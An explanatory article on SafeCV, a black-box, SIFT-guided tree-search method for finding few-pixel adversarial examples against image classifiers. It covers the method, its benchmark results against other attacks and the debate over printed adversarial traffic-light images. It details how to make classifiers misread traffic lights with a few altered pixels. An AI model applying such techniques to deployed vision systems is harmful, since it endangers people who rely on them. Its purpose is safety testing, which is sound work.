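# SafeCV: feature-guided black-box safety testing of image classifiers

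## What SafeCV tests and where it came from

SafeCV is a method, and a software package implementing it, for finding small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. The user supplies an image and a network that classifies images. SafeCV changes a few pixels, checks how the network classifies the result, and repeats this to find the smallest change that alters the classification. It never inspects the network's inner workings. It uses distinctive spots in the image to decide where to make changes, and a tree search like those in game-playing programs to decide which changes to pursue. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, presented it as a way to test image classifiers before people rely on them in applications such as self-driving cars. In one of their examples, YOLO, a network that detects objects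 in real time, correctly recognised a red traffic light in a picture taken in Oxford, but classified it as an oven after SafeCV added 11 white pixels.

Matthew Wicker was then an undergraduate at the University of Georgia, visiting Oxford for a summer internship. Xiaowei Huang was at the University of Liverpool and Marta Kwiatkowska at Oxford. Kwiatkowska works on model checking, the automatic proof that hardware or software meets its specification. *Are we safe in self-driving cars?* (Kwiatkowska, 2017) places SafeCV within a programme to bring such proofs to neural networks. Wicker and colleagues put the paper online in October 2017 and published it the following April in the proceedings of TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing systems. They also released the code on GitHub. PyPI's *SafeCV* page lists version 0.0.3 of a Python package, a 6.4-kilobyte archive with no description.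 *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) still used SafeCV's example of a red light that is classified as green after a one-pixel change.

### Adversarial examples and distances

A classifier N takes an image α and gives each class c a confidence N(α,c) between 0 and 1, calculated by normalising the network's raw scores. Its decision N(α) is the class with the highest confidence. An image w pixels wide and h pixels high, with ch colour channels, is represented as a list of w × h × ch numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Wicker and colleagues call each of these numbers a dimension and use "pixel" only for a position in the image.

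Given an original image α, a way of measuring distance, and a limit d, an adversarial example is an image α′ within d of α for which N(α′) differs from N(α). Targeted safety for a class c means that no image within d of α is classified as c. Non-targeted safety is stronger and requires every image within d of α to be classified as N(α). For example, a network might sort dashboard photographs into "red", "green" and "no light". If some change within the limit d can switch a photograph's class from "red" to "no light", but none can switch it to "green", the network has targeted safety for green at that photograph but lacks non-targeted safety. Both properties concern a single image, so a network may have them at one photograph but not another.

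The definition compares the network's own classifications of α and α′. Human judgment enters only through the choice of d, which should be small enough that anyone would give both images the same label. In an earlier paper from Oxford, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) made this an explicit assumption and left the user to specify the region. Nobody has a perfect measure of how different two images look to a person, so researchers use a family of simple distances. L0 counts the places where two images differ. L1 adds up the sizes of the differences. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and L∞ is the largest single difference.

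A 32 × 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 dimensions. One way to alter it is to raise one pixel's red value by 0.4 and its green value by 0.3. Another is to raise every dimension by 0.01.

| Distance from the original | One pixel altered strongly | Every dimension raised by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, counting pixels | 1 | 1,024 |
| L0, counting dimensions | 2 | 3,072 |
| L1 | 0.7 | 30.72 |
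| L2 | 0.5 | about 0.55 |
| L∞ | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The two alterations are nearly the same distance from the original under L2, but L0 and L∞ rank them in opposite orders. A search that minimises L0 tends to produce a few conspicuous specks, while one that minimises L∞ tends to produce a faint change across the whole picture. Wicker and colleagues call the distance from the original to an adversarial example its severity, and concede that no single distance measure is right in principle. Their published comparisons use L0.

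The first two rows of the table matter for reading those comparisons. The main rival method counts changed pixels, while SafeCV counts changed dimensions, as explained in a footnote to the paper. The two counts agree for grey-scale pictures, where each pixel has one dimension. In a colour picture, one changed pixel may mean one, two or three changed dimensions, so a rival's score of 6 corresponds to anything from 6 to 18 on SafeCV's measure.

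### What a test can show and what takes a proof

In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) call the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example the maximum safe radius. The network's decision never changes inside that radius.

Testing can give an upper bound on this radius, and verification can give a lower bound. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 3 shows that the radius is at most 3, and a better attack may later lower that bound. A proof that no adversarial example exists within distance 1 shows that the radius is greater than 1. An attack that finds no adversarial example gives no bound, because it may have missed one. Kwiatkowska (2018), in the lecture slides *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, calls the search for adversarial examples falsification and uses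 verification for ruling them out. An attack alone can determine the radius in one case, when distance is the number of pixels changed and the attack succeeds by changing one. The radius is then exactly 1, because any altered image differs from the original in at least one pixel.

A proof has to cover infinitely many images, so it needs a way to extend results from tested images to those in between. SafeCV's theory uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the network's confidence can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the constant for a class is 2, moving the image by 0.1 changes the confidence in that class by at most 0.2. According to Wu and colleagues, such a constant exists for every network with bounded inputs, including all the image classifiers they studied, though a tight value is hard to estimate.

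The constant is useful when combined with the confidence margin, the gap between the network's confidence in its chosen class and in the runner-up. Suppose a network assigns 0.80 to "red" and 0.15 to "green", a margin of 0.65, and the constant is 2 for every class. Per unit of distance, confidence in "red" can fall by at most 2 and confidence in "green" can rise by at most 2, so the gap closes at a rate of at most 4. One run of the network is therefore enough to show that every image within a distance of 0.65/4, or about 0.16, is also classified as "red". With a constant of 200, that radius would be a hundred times smaller, which is why the looseness of the estimate matters so much in practice.

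### The methods SafeCV answered

Kwiatkowska's slides distinguish black-box from white-box methods by what the tester can access. A black-box tester can only feed inputs to the network and read its outputs, while a white-box tester also has the training data, the architecture, the weights and the activation functions. In 2017, most of the strong methods for finding adversarial examples were white-box.

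A tester who has the network's weights can compute how much each output would change if any one input dimension changed slightly. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, uses these derivatives. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attack computes the matrix of derivatives ∂F_j(x)/∂x_i for each output j and input dimension i, and uses it to rank the dimensions by their influence on the classification. It then changes the most influential ones, recomputes the matrix and repeats until the network gives the wrong class. It succeeded 97% of the time while altering 4.02% of the input features on average. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) criticises the attack as slow. It also distinguishes the original version, JSMA-Z, in which F is the logits (the raw scores before normalisation), from JSMA-F,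 in which F is the normalised confidences. Both variants recur in later comparisons.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead treated the search as an optimisation problem. Their attack minimises the sum of two terms, one that rewards the wrong classification and one that penalises distance from the original. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) attributes much of the attack's strength to practical choices: it works with logits, rewrites the pixel values in terms of a variable that keeps them within the permitted range, and finds the best weighting between the two terms by binary search. L0 counts changes, which gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, so the L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly and each time freezes the pixels that contributed least, until too few remain to fool the network. This version, which became the method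 to beat, ran 2 to 10 times slower than Carlini and Wagner's own optimised JSMA but found much smaller changes.

Both attacks need derivatives, which a tester can't compute without the network's weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) got round this by training a substitute network. They sent inputs to the target, trained the substitute to imitate its answers, and attacked the substitute with white-box methods. The attack relies on adversarial examples often transferring, meaning that an image that fools one network also fools another. After 800 queries, it fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. Wicker and colleagues objected that the method still follows gradients, though those of a different network, and that it has to sample the target heavily to train the substitute. The first objection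 is fair, but the second is weaker, because 800 queries is a modest number and SafeCV also queries the network repeatedly. SafeCV was also not the first attack to work without a substitute, since Wicker and colleagues cite an earlier method that searches at random around the image.

If these attacks fail on an image, they establish nothing about it, but constraint solving can still give a definite answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver for networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network is linear except at the ReLUs, so a claim such as "no input in this region receives class c" becomes a set of linear constraints plus one condition per ReLU. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the solver to convolutional networks,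 describes Reluplex's central technique, in which the input and output of a ReLU may be temporarily inconsistent and the algorithm repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. Where repair is not enough, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It ends with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

Verification is limited by the size of the network. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks had 300 ReLUs each and were ten times larger than those earlier verifiers could analyse. Huang and colleagues counted 630,016 ReLUs in their network for MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and doubted that a method that encodes the whole network at once could handle one that large.

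Their own answer was DLV (Deep Learning Verification), from which SafeCV descends. DLV replaces the continuous neighbourhood of an image with a finite set of steps and checks whether any sequence of steps changes the class. If none does, it moves to the next layer of the network and repeats the check on the values there, with finer steps. A toy example in the paper shows why finer steps help. A small network sorts points in the plane by whether they lie above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), DLV first tried the eight neighbours one unit away and found no change of class, although the region contained points of the other class. With finer steps in the first hidden layer, it found one.

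If the steps are small enough that no change of class can occur between them, an exhaustive search that finds no adversarial example proves that none exists in the region searched. Huang and colleagues admitted that computing such steps is impractical, and on large networks DLV examined only part of each layer. It reported one street-sign photograph safe after considering 20,000 of a layer's 3,211,264 dimensions, so the result applies only to those 20,000. DLV also needed the network's code and weights, and took from seconds to 20 minutes to find an adversarial example for a small colour image.

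In 2017, testers could use fast attacks that offered no guarantee, or methods whose guarantees covered only small networks or selected parts of large ones. Nearly every option required access to the network's internals. Wicker and colleagues thought this requirement was a poor fit for systems that keep learning after deployment, since their parameters keep changing. They wanted a test that used only the network's outputs and could, under stated conditions, prove safety if the search found no adversarial example. They kept DLV's finite steps and its use of Monte Carlo tree search to explore many paths, but dropped its layer-by-layer analysis. The conditions involve a Lipschitz constant, which is hard to establish in black-box testing because queries that find a rapid change in the network's confidence cannot rule out a faster change elsewhere.

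Without access to the network's internals, SafeCV has no gradient to indicate which of several thousand dimensions to change first. Wicker and colleagues turned to the image instead because of how adversarial examples transfer between networks. Other researchers had found that the same adversarial example can fool several networks even though their gradient directions are orthogonal. Wicker and colleagues inferred that such examples may depend more on the image than on any one network's gradient, so a description of the image's salient features could guide the search. They offered this as a reasonable interpretation and did not test it separately. They also did not assume that a classical feature detector and a neural network pick out the same features, so SafeCV revises the guide during the search based on the network's outputs.

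## How the search finds a small change

SafeCV runs SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform), a standard computer-vision algorithm, on the image before testing any altered version on the network. It turns the distinctive spots that SIFT finds into a probability distribution over the pixels. The tree search then draws the pixels to change from this distribution.

### From keypoints to a saliency distribution

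Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, describes SIFT as a way to match photographs of the same object taken at different distances and angles. The algorithm makes a series of increasingly blurred copies of the image and subtracts neighbouring copies from each other. Blurring removes fine detail first, so each difference image contains mostly detail of one size. SIFT then compares every point in a difference image with its 8 neighbours in that image and 9 in each of the difference images one step finer and one step coarser. A point becomes a candidate keypoint if its value is higher than all 26 or lower than all 26. Each time the blur has doubled, the algorithm keeps only every second pixel in each row and column and repeats the process, so finding large spots takes less computation. Later steps calculate each candidate's exact position and discard the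 unstable ones.

A white disc on a black background shows why a keypoint has a size as well as a position. The disc produces a single maximum, at the blur level that matches its width. Photographs produce many more maxima, and according to Lowe, a 500 × 500 pixel image typically yields about 2,000 stable keypoints, or one for every 125 pixels.

SafeCV uses four numbers for each keypoint: its two coordinates, its size and its response strength. Wicker and colleagues describe the response strength as a measure of how persistently the keypoint shows up across different amounts of blur. They place a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, over each keypoint. For a keypoint i in column x_i with size s_i, the horizontal part of the curve at column x is

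G_i(x) = exp(−(x − x_i)² / 2s_i²) / √(2πs_i²)

and the vertical part has the same form. The size therefore acts as the standard deviation, although the accompanying text calls it the variance. Each Gaussian also gets a weight equal to its keypoint's share of the total response strength. Three keypoints with strengths 6, 3 and 1 would get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first had a size of 5 pixels, nearly half the pixels drawn from its Gaussian would lie within 5 columns and 5 rows of its centre.

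The weighted Gaussians together form the saliency distribution. Wicker and colleagues wanted the search to be able to change any pixel, but keypoints alone do not cover the whole image. A Gaussian never reaches zero, so the distribution gives every pixel some chance of being chosen, though that chance can be tiny. At 30 pixels from the centre of a keypoint of size 5, the curve is at about one 65-millionth of its peak.

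Both versions of the paper write the combination as a product of the weighted Gaussians, which is almost certainly a mistake. Take two keypoints of equal size in columns 10 and 50. The product of their curves is a single bell centred on column 30, where there is no keypoint, and the weights don't affect its shape. Wicker and colleagues call their model a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum with one peak at each keypoint. The procedure in their appendix fits the sum. It first draws a keypoint according to its weight, then draws a pixel from that keypoint's Gaussian. Drawing the keypoint first also ensures that the pixel's row and column come from the same keypoint. If a program drew the column from one mixture and the row from another, keypoints at (10, 10) and (50, 50) would lead it to pick pixels around (10, 50) and (50, 10) as well.

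### The game

Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a turn-based game between two players. The position is the current version of the image, starting from the original. Player I picks a keypoint. Player II then picks a set of pixels and whether to raise or lower their values. SafeCV changes those values by a fixed step τ, keeping them within the permitted range. The game ends when the network assigns the image to the target class (or to any wrong class in a non-targeted test), or when the image is further than d from the original.

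Player I's reward at the end is 1/severity, so maximising it means finding the smallest adversarial change. Under L0, an adversarial example that changes two dimensions gives a reward of 0.5, and one that changes ten gives 0.1. The same formula applies to plays that leave the permitted region without success. Their reward is less than 1/d, while any adversarial example inside the region gives at least 1/d. The difference can be very small. If d is 10, a play that fails at distance 11 gives 0.09 and one that succeeds at distance 10 gives 0.10.

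An online version of the paper added a second term to the severity, meant to penalise changes that a person would notice. The term measured how far the alteration had shifted the saliency distribution, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Wicker and colleagues left the term out of their comparisons with other attacks, and the published version defines severity by the ordinary distance alone.

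Player II can be a cooperator, which picks the pixels that help player I most; an adversary, which picks those that help least; or "nature", which draws pixels from the saliency distribution and chooses the direction at random. Suppose an image has two keypoints, and player II's choices can lead to any severity from 2 to 30 through keypoint A and from 5 to 8 through keypoint B. Player I should choose A with a cooperator, reaching 2, and B with an adversary, which limits the severity to 8. Wicker and colleagues call the range from 2 to 8 the severity interval, and the result against nature falls within it.

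Only the cooperative game looks for the nearest adversarial example, and its two players are effectively one searcher making each decision in two stages. The game form matters more for the other two roles, which concern how much the choice of pixels near a keypoint affects the outcome. Wu and colleagues later dropped the nature role and made player I the adversary instead of player II. In their version, player I picks features to make the attack as hard as possible, while player II still tries to find the smallest change.

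In principle, a computer could solve the game exactly. Wicker and colleagues prove that player I has a best keypoint for each version of the image, regardless of the earlier moves, so it needs neither randomness nor memory. The time needed to solve the game grows polynomially with the number of positions, but that number grows exponentially with the length of play. For the small images in standard test sets, they estimate roughly 1,000 choices per move and 20 moves, which gives 1000^20, or 10^60, sequences. For the larger photographs of the ImageNet competition, they estimate 50000^100, or about 10^470.

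These figures overstate the number of different images, because the order of the changes doesn't matter. Twenty different pixels can be changed in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders with the same result. Dividing 10^60 by that number still leaves more than 10^41 images, far too many to check, so SafeCV samples the game.

### The tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of the moves it has tried. The root is the original image, the branches are moves, and each node stores how many times the search has passed through it and the total reward from those visits. One round of the search has four steps.

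In selection, the search starts at the root and follows promising branches until it reaches a node it has not yet explored. In expansion, it adds that node's possible next moves to the tree. In simulation, it plays random moves from a new node until the game ends, drawing keypoints weighted by response strength and pixels from the keypoints' Gaussians. It does not store these moves. In backpropagation, it adds the game's reward to every node on the path back to the root and raises each node's visit count by one.

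Selection has to balance branches that have done well against branches that have hardly been tried. SafeCV scores each branch j by

mean reward of j + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the number of visits to the parent node and n_j the number of times the search has taken branch j. The rule comes from work on how a gambler should divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. The second term is large for a neglected branch and shrinks as the visits add up.

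For example, a parent node might have 20 visits, 17 to keypoint A with a mean reward of 0.20 and 3 to keypoint B with a mean reward of 0.10. A scores 0.20 + √(2 ln 20 / 17), or about 0.79. B scores 0.10 + √(2 ln 20 / 3), or about 1.51. The search therefore tries B next, although A's mean reward is twice as high. If B's mean stayed at 0.10, the search would try B ten times in a row before A's score was higher.

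The rule assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Under L0 they always fall in that range, because the smallest possible severity is 1, but on large images they cluster near zero. Suppose every play through one branch ends at distance 100 and every play through another at distance 200. The first branch is twice as good, but the mean rewards are 0.010 and 0.005, and the second term of the score outweighs the difference. Of 10,000 visits, only about 54% would go to the better branch.

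Wu and colleagues instead store the distance itself as the reward and divide d by the branch's mean distance to get the first term of the score. With d at 200, the same two branches get first terms of 2 and 1, a difference large enough to affect which branch the search chooses. They also choose the next branch at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one.

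After a set time or number of rounds, SafeCV makes the root's child with the highest mean reward the new root and continues from there. This keeps the tree manageable but can discard the best result. For example, if ten plays through one branch produce one adversarial example of severity 1 and nine of severity 20, while every play through another branch ends at severity 5, the mean rewards are 0.145 and 0.20. The search then moves to the second branch, although the smallest change is in the first. The version by Wu and colleagues keeps the original image as the root throughout, and each node records the best image found below it.

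### When to stop and what SafeCV actually ran

Because the game is finite, the search would find the best strategy if it explored the whole tree. The tree is too large for that to be practical, so Wicker and colleagues have the user choose a small number ε, and the program stops after 1/ε consecutive rounds (rounded up) without finding a less severe adversarial example. With ε at 0.1 it stops after 10 such rounds, and with ε at 0.05 after 20. They call this 1/ε-convergence, although a run of unlucky rounds can stop the search before it reaches the true minimum. The user can also set a time limit, since the search can stop at any point and return the best example it has found.

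The experiments used a much narrower game than the theory allows. Player II was always a cooperator, although the random play-outs treated it as nature. Each move changed every dimension of a single pixel, setting them all to their upper or lower limit rather than shifting them by a small step. An upward move therefore turns a colour pixel white, as with the 11 white pixels on the Oxford traffic light, and a downward move turns it black.

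Changing pixels only to black or white suits a search that minimises L0, since a large change to a dimension adds no more to the L0 distance than a small one and is more likely to affect the network. It also greatly reduces the number of options. A 32 × 32 colour image has at most 2,048 possible first moves, two for each pixel. But the search doesn't test a network against other changes, such as turning a pixel bright red or mid-grey, and it can't find an adversarial example that depends on a faint change spread over many pixels.

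### Whether keypoints are a good guide

Searching near SIFT keypoints saves time only if networks tend to be sensitive there. Wicker and colleagues assume that when any visual system misclassifies an object, the structure and composition of the image must have played a large role. Before neural networks took over image recognition, engineers relied on methods such as SIFT to find structural elements. SIFT is deterministic and well understood, but turning its output into a classification is difficult. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, classify well. It was unknown how far they rely on the same elements, but Wicker and colleagues expected some overlap. A few well-placed white pixels might make a network respond as if a structure were present, or might disguise one that is.

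The argument is plausible but loose. Lowe chose keypoints that are easy to find again in another photograph, and these may not matter to the picture's class. Lowe also points out that many features in a cluttered image come from the background. In a dashboard photograph, shop signs and tree branches may easily produce more keypoints than the traffic light. In small images, keypoints are a coarse guide because there are so few of them. At the density Lowe gives for a typical photograph, a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels would have about six.

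Wicker and colleagues let the search revise the keypoint weights, since the keypoints SIFT ranks highly may not be the ones that affect the network. The search initially chooses keypoints by response strength. As rewards come back, it shifts from strong keypoints whose pixels never affect the classification to weak ones that lead to small adversarial examples. The correction is only partial because the play-outs continue to use the original weights, so a sensitive spot far from every keypoint may go untested for a long time.

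The paper illustrates the reweighting by running the search on one ImageNet photograph with four target classes. The network classified the image as a crane after 572 pixel changes, a bell after 1,895, a fountain after 2,172 and a castle after 2,553. The saliency distribution ended up slightly different each time, and the paper calls these differences subtle but crucial. The runs show that the weights respond to the network, but showing that starting from SIFT helped would require a comparison with the same search started from a uniform distribution. Some of the variation may also be chance, because each target had only one run, with no attempt to refine the result.

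Wu and colleagues also use alternatives to SIFT. They divide images into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, or rank pixels by how strongly each one affects the network's classification and group those of similar rank. For a small picture of a ship, the most influential groups roughly traced the ship's silhouette. The researchers used this ranking instead of SIFT when they tested how their search converged. The ranking directly measures the influence that SIFT is meant to approximate, but it must be computed for each network, whereas SIFT keypoints depend only on the image.

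The tree search itself doesn't require keypoints, or even images. Wicker and colleagues propose applying it to other inputs by dividing the input dimensions into meaningful groups and letting player I choose among them. A sound recording, for example, might be divided into short time segments. Even rough expert knowledge of which parts of the input matter can supply the starting weights. Without such knowledge, the search could start from a regular division and random weights and learn from the network's outputs which groups matter, though it would take longer to converge. Wu and colleagues make the same claim for any classification task whose inputs can be suitably divided, but they too ran their experiments on images.

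## What the experiments and later retests found

### The 2018 comparison

Wicker and colleagues ran SafeCV on 1,000 random images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". Any wrong class counted as a success, and the search was limited to about a minute per image. Their table compares SafeCV's mean L0 distances, where lower is better, with those of the two main white-box attacks.

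| Dataset | SafeCV | Carlini-Wagner | JSMA-F | JSMA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.1 | 8.5 | 17 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 5.8 | 25 | 20 |

By these figures, SafeCV made larger changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack but smaller ones than either version of JSMA, even though JSMA uses the network's weights.

The comparison is weak evidence because Wicker and colleagues measured only SafeCV's column and copied the other three from a paper by Carlini and Wagner, who tested separately trained networks. Wicker and colleagues report in their appendix that their MNIST network had the same layers as Carlini and Wagner's, but networks with the same layers but different weights can have different adversarial examples. Their CIFAR-10 network came from an example program for the Keras software library.

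The CIFAR-10 row also mixes pixels and dimensions, so it is unclear which attack made the smaller change. Each pixel has three color channels, so Carlini and Wagner's 5.8 pixels could mean up to 17.4 dimensions. SafeCV alters whole pixels, so its 9 dimensions should be about three pixels. That would be fewer than 5.8, yet Wicker and colleagues wrote that their method did not beat Carlini and Wagner's.

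### The six-tool retest

Wu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison when they introduced DeepGame, SafeCV's successor. They trained one network for each dataset, ran six tools on the first 1,000 test images with a ten-minute limit, and counted changed pixels for every tool. They left out images the network already misclassified, because some tools record a distance of zero for these. That matters on CIFAR-10, where the network was only 78.3% accurate. Besides the attacks in the earlier table, they included DLV and L0-TRE, the same group's tool for testing many altered images at once on a GPU.

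| Tool | MNIST: mean pixels (standard deviation) | MNIST: mean seconds | CIFAR-10: mean pixels (standard deviation) | CIFAR-10: mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 (2.48) | 4.06 | 2.86 (1.97) | 5.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 (4.91) | 17.06 | 3.52 (2.67) | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 (6.15) | 0.17 | 2.62 (2.55) | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 (5.34) | 180.79 | 3.52 (2.23) | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 (17.77) | 12.37 | 9.19 (9.42) | 26.31 |
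| JSMA | 33.86 (22.07) | 3.16 | 19.61 (20.94) | 0.79 |

In the retest, SafeCV came fifth on both datasets. It changed about four times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-10. Its speed advantage was also smaller than first reported. Wicker and colleagues had written that JSMA takes several minutes per image and the Carlini-Wagner attack ten times as long. But JSMA was faster than SafeCV on both datasets in the retest, and the Carlini-Wagner attack was faster than SafeCV on CIFAR-10.

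MNIST images are grey-scale, so a difference in units can't explain why SafeCV's mean on MNIST nearly doubled, from 14.1 to 27.96. The networks and images were different, and SafeCV may also have searched for less time, since it stopped after 12 seconds on average. But another paper from the group, *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018), casts doubt on that timing. It reports that on MNIST, L0-TRE was 18 times faster than JSMA, 100 times faster than Carlini-Wagner, 1,050 times faster than DLV and 357 times faster than SafeCV. The first three ratios match the table above almost exactly, but the table implies a ratio of 73 for SafeCV. A ratio of 357 would mean that SafeCV took about 61 seconds per image, close to the one-minute limit of the original experiment. If SafeCV did run for a minute, a shorter search can't explain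 the worse result.

DLV's settings suggest that more time might have helped SafeCV. Wu and colleagues ran DLV in a mode called "sift_twoPlayer", which is apparently closely related to SafeCV's search. On MNIST, DLV changed fewer than half as many pixels as SafeCV but took three minutes per image.

All three SafeCV authors also worked on the retest. They knew how to run their own tool, but they stood to gain if DeepGame looked better than its predecessor. DeepGame also had an advantage in this test because it ranked pixels by their effect on the network instead of using SIFT. Even so, SafeCV's fifth place does not look like an accident. The 9 in the original table may have been a pixel count, since the CIFAR-10 mean in the retest was 9.19 pixels, but the networks were different and the match could be a coincidence.

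### Traffic lights and large photographs

Wicker and colleagues also tested a winning entry in a traffic-light recognition contest run by Nexar, a dashboard-camera company. The network sorts photographs into "red", "green" and "no light", and classified about 87% of test images correctly. Each photograph has 112 × 112 pixels, or 37,632 dimensions. On 1,000 photographs, SafeCV changed the classification by altering an average of 4.85 dimensions, and took 0.303 seconds per image, including reading and writing the files.

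They then searched for the most dangerous mistake, wrongly classifying a light as green. About 500 of the photographs were not already classified as green. SafeCV made the network classify all of them as green, with a mean L0 of 3.23 dimensions and a mean time of 0.21 seconds. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 95% confidence.

The targeted test needed fewer changes, even though forcing one particular wrong class can never be easier than forcing any wrong class on the same image. The difference must therefore come mostly from the images. If the search worked about equally well in both tests, the photographs that the network classified as green needed about 6.5 dimensions on average, twice as many as the others. This network was therefore easier to push towards "green" than away from it.

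The Nexar results are SafeCV's most convincing because they don't depend on a comparison with other attacks. Each successful attack is a concrete failure of the network, and where changing one pixel was enough, no attack could have changed fewer. However, the results cover one small network with three convolutional layers, and Wicker and colleagues point out that a real car would also use other sensors.

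Larger photographs needed many more changes. On VGG16, a well-known network for ImageNet photographs, the paper shows four examples:

- a great white shark classified as a tiger shark after 113 manipulations
- a crutch classified as a bakery after 143
- an ice lolly classified as a nipple after 241
- a pinwheel classified as a radio telescope after 287

Wicker and colleagues give no average for VGG16, so these examples show that the search can work at that scale but not how well it usually works.

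The researchers also plotted how the search improved over time. For two MNIST digits, a 2 misclassified as a 7 and a 6 misclassified as a 5, the search settled on two-pixel changes in fewer than 50 rounds, and they confirmed that these were optimal. Such a check is feasible for small changes. Each digit has 784 pixels, so ruling out every one-pixel change to black or white takes at most 1,568 tests. These digits were easier than most, given the average of 14.1 pixels.

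The plots for harder images are less informative. They compare the best severity so far with the severity from the current round and the average over the last ten rounds, and Wicker and colleagues take the narrowing gap as evidence of convergence. But when a round finds no adversarial example, the program returns the best earlier one, so a run of failures also closes the gap, even if a much smaller adversarial change exists.

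### The dispute over printed images

All these tests fed altered files directly to a network. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that such results matter little on the road, because a moving car sees a sign or a light from many distances and angles, and adversarial examples stop working as these change.

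Wicker and colleagues printed the altered picture of an Oxford traffic light that YOLO had classified as an oven. They photographed the print from several angles and distances and ran YOLO on the photographs. It classified the lights as ovens, television screens or microwaves, and in one case as a pizza. YOLO still recognised the traffic lights in the paper's comparison photographs, apparently of the unaltered picture, so printing alone is unlikely to have caused the errors.

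One surviving example is enough to refute the claim that changes of angle and distance always stop an attack from working. It doesn't show how often attacks survive, and Wicker and colleagues give no success rate. A flat print is also an easier test than a real street, because the traffic light, the background and the white dots all move together when someone tilts the sheet. On a street, an attacker would have to attach the dots to real objects, and any dot behind the traffic light would shift relative to it as the car approached.

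Wicker and colleagues credited the result to SIFT's tolerance of changes in scale and rotation. This explanation is weak, because SIFT only guides where SafeCV tries changes, and YOLO never receives the keypoints. The search also tests changes only from the original viewpoint, so it doesn't select for ones that work from several. A simpler explanation is that pure white dots survive printing and photographing better than faint changes do. Printing examples from the same search without SIFT would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper includes no such test.

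Athalye and colleagues addressed the problem more directly in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They optimised the alteration over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions instead of just one viewpoint, then 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most angles. This is much stronger evidence against Lu and colleagues' general claim. But the method needs the network's gradients and recolours the object's whole surface, so it doesn't show that a few white pixels would work on a real traffic light.

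Black-box attacks with visible marks have improved since then, though mostly on digital images. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1% of a photograph with thin rectangles that look like scratches. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the attack fooled VGG-16 on every image, using 231 queries on average. It fooled ResNet-50, another standard network, on 92.8% of images. The paper does not assume that anyone could reproduce the marks on a real object. One per cent of a 224 × 224 photograph is about 500 pixels, more than SafeCV changed in any of its VGG16 examples.

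### Few-pixel attacks since SafeCV

Later researchers usually fix the number of pixels an attack may change and measure how many queries it needs. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts by choosing the allowed number of pixels at random and giving each a random extreme colour, such as black, white or pure red. At each step, it swaps some of the chosen pixels for new random ones and queries the network. It keeps the swap only if the confidence margin narrows. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

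With 50 of an ImageNet photograph's 50,176 pixels and at most 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS raised the error rate of a VGG network to 98.2% and of a ResNet to 95.8%. The best white-box attack in the same test reached 87.0% and 81.2%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the VGG network on every image it had classified correctly, using 171 queries on average and a median of 25. SafeCV's four VGG16 examples needed 113 to 287 manipulations. Croce and colleagues did not include SafeCV in their ImageNet comparison, and the SafeCV paper reported seconds instead of queries, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

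Sparse-RS ignores the content of the image when it chooses pixels, which raises the question of how much SafeCV gained from SIFT. An experiment in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) suggests that the choice of pixels may matter less than how a search decides which changes to keep. The paper introduces a white-box attack that uses gradients to propose pixels and keeps only changes that bring the network closer to a mistake. In tests on five CIFAR-10 networks, the attack failed on 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more of the images when it chose pixels uniformly at random, and on 11.5 to 29.2 points more when it accepted every change.

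SafeCV's reward has no such step-by-step signal, so a change that lowers the network's confidence in "red" from 99% to 51% brings no reward by itself. This probably explains part of the gap between SafeCV and later attacks, although nobody has tested SafeCV with a different reward.

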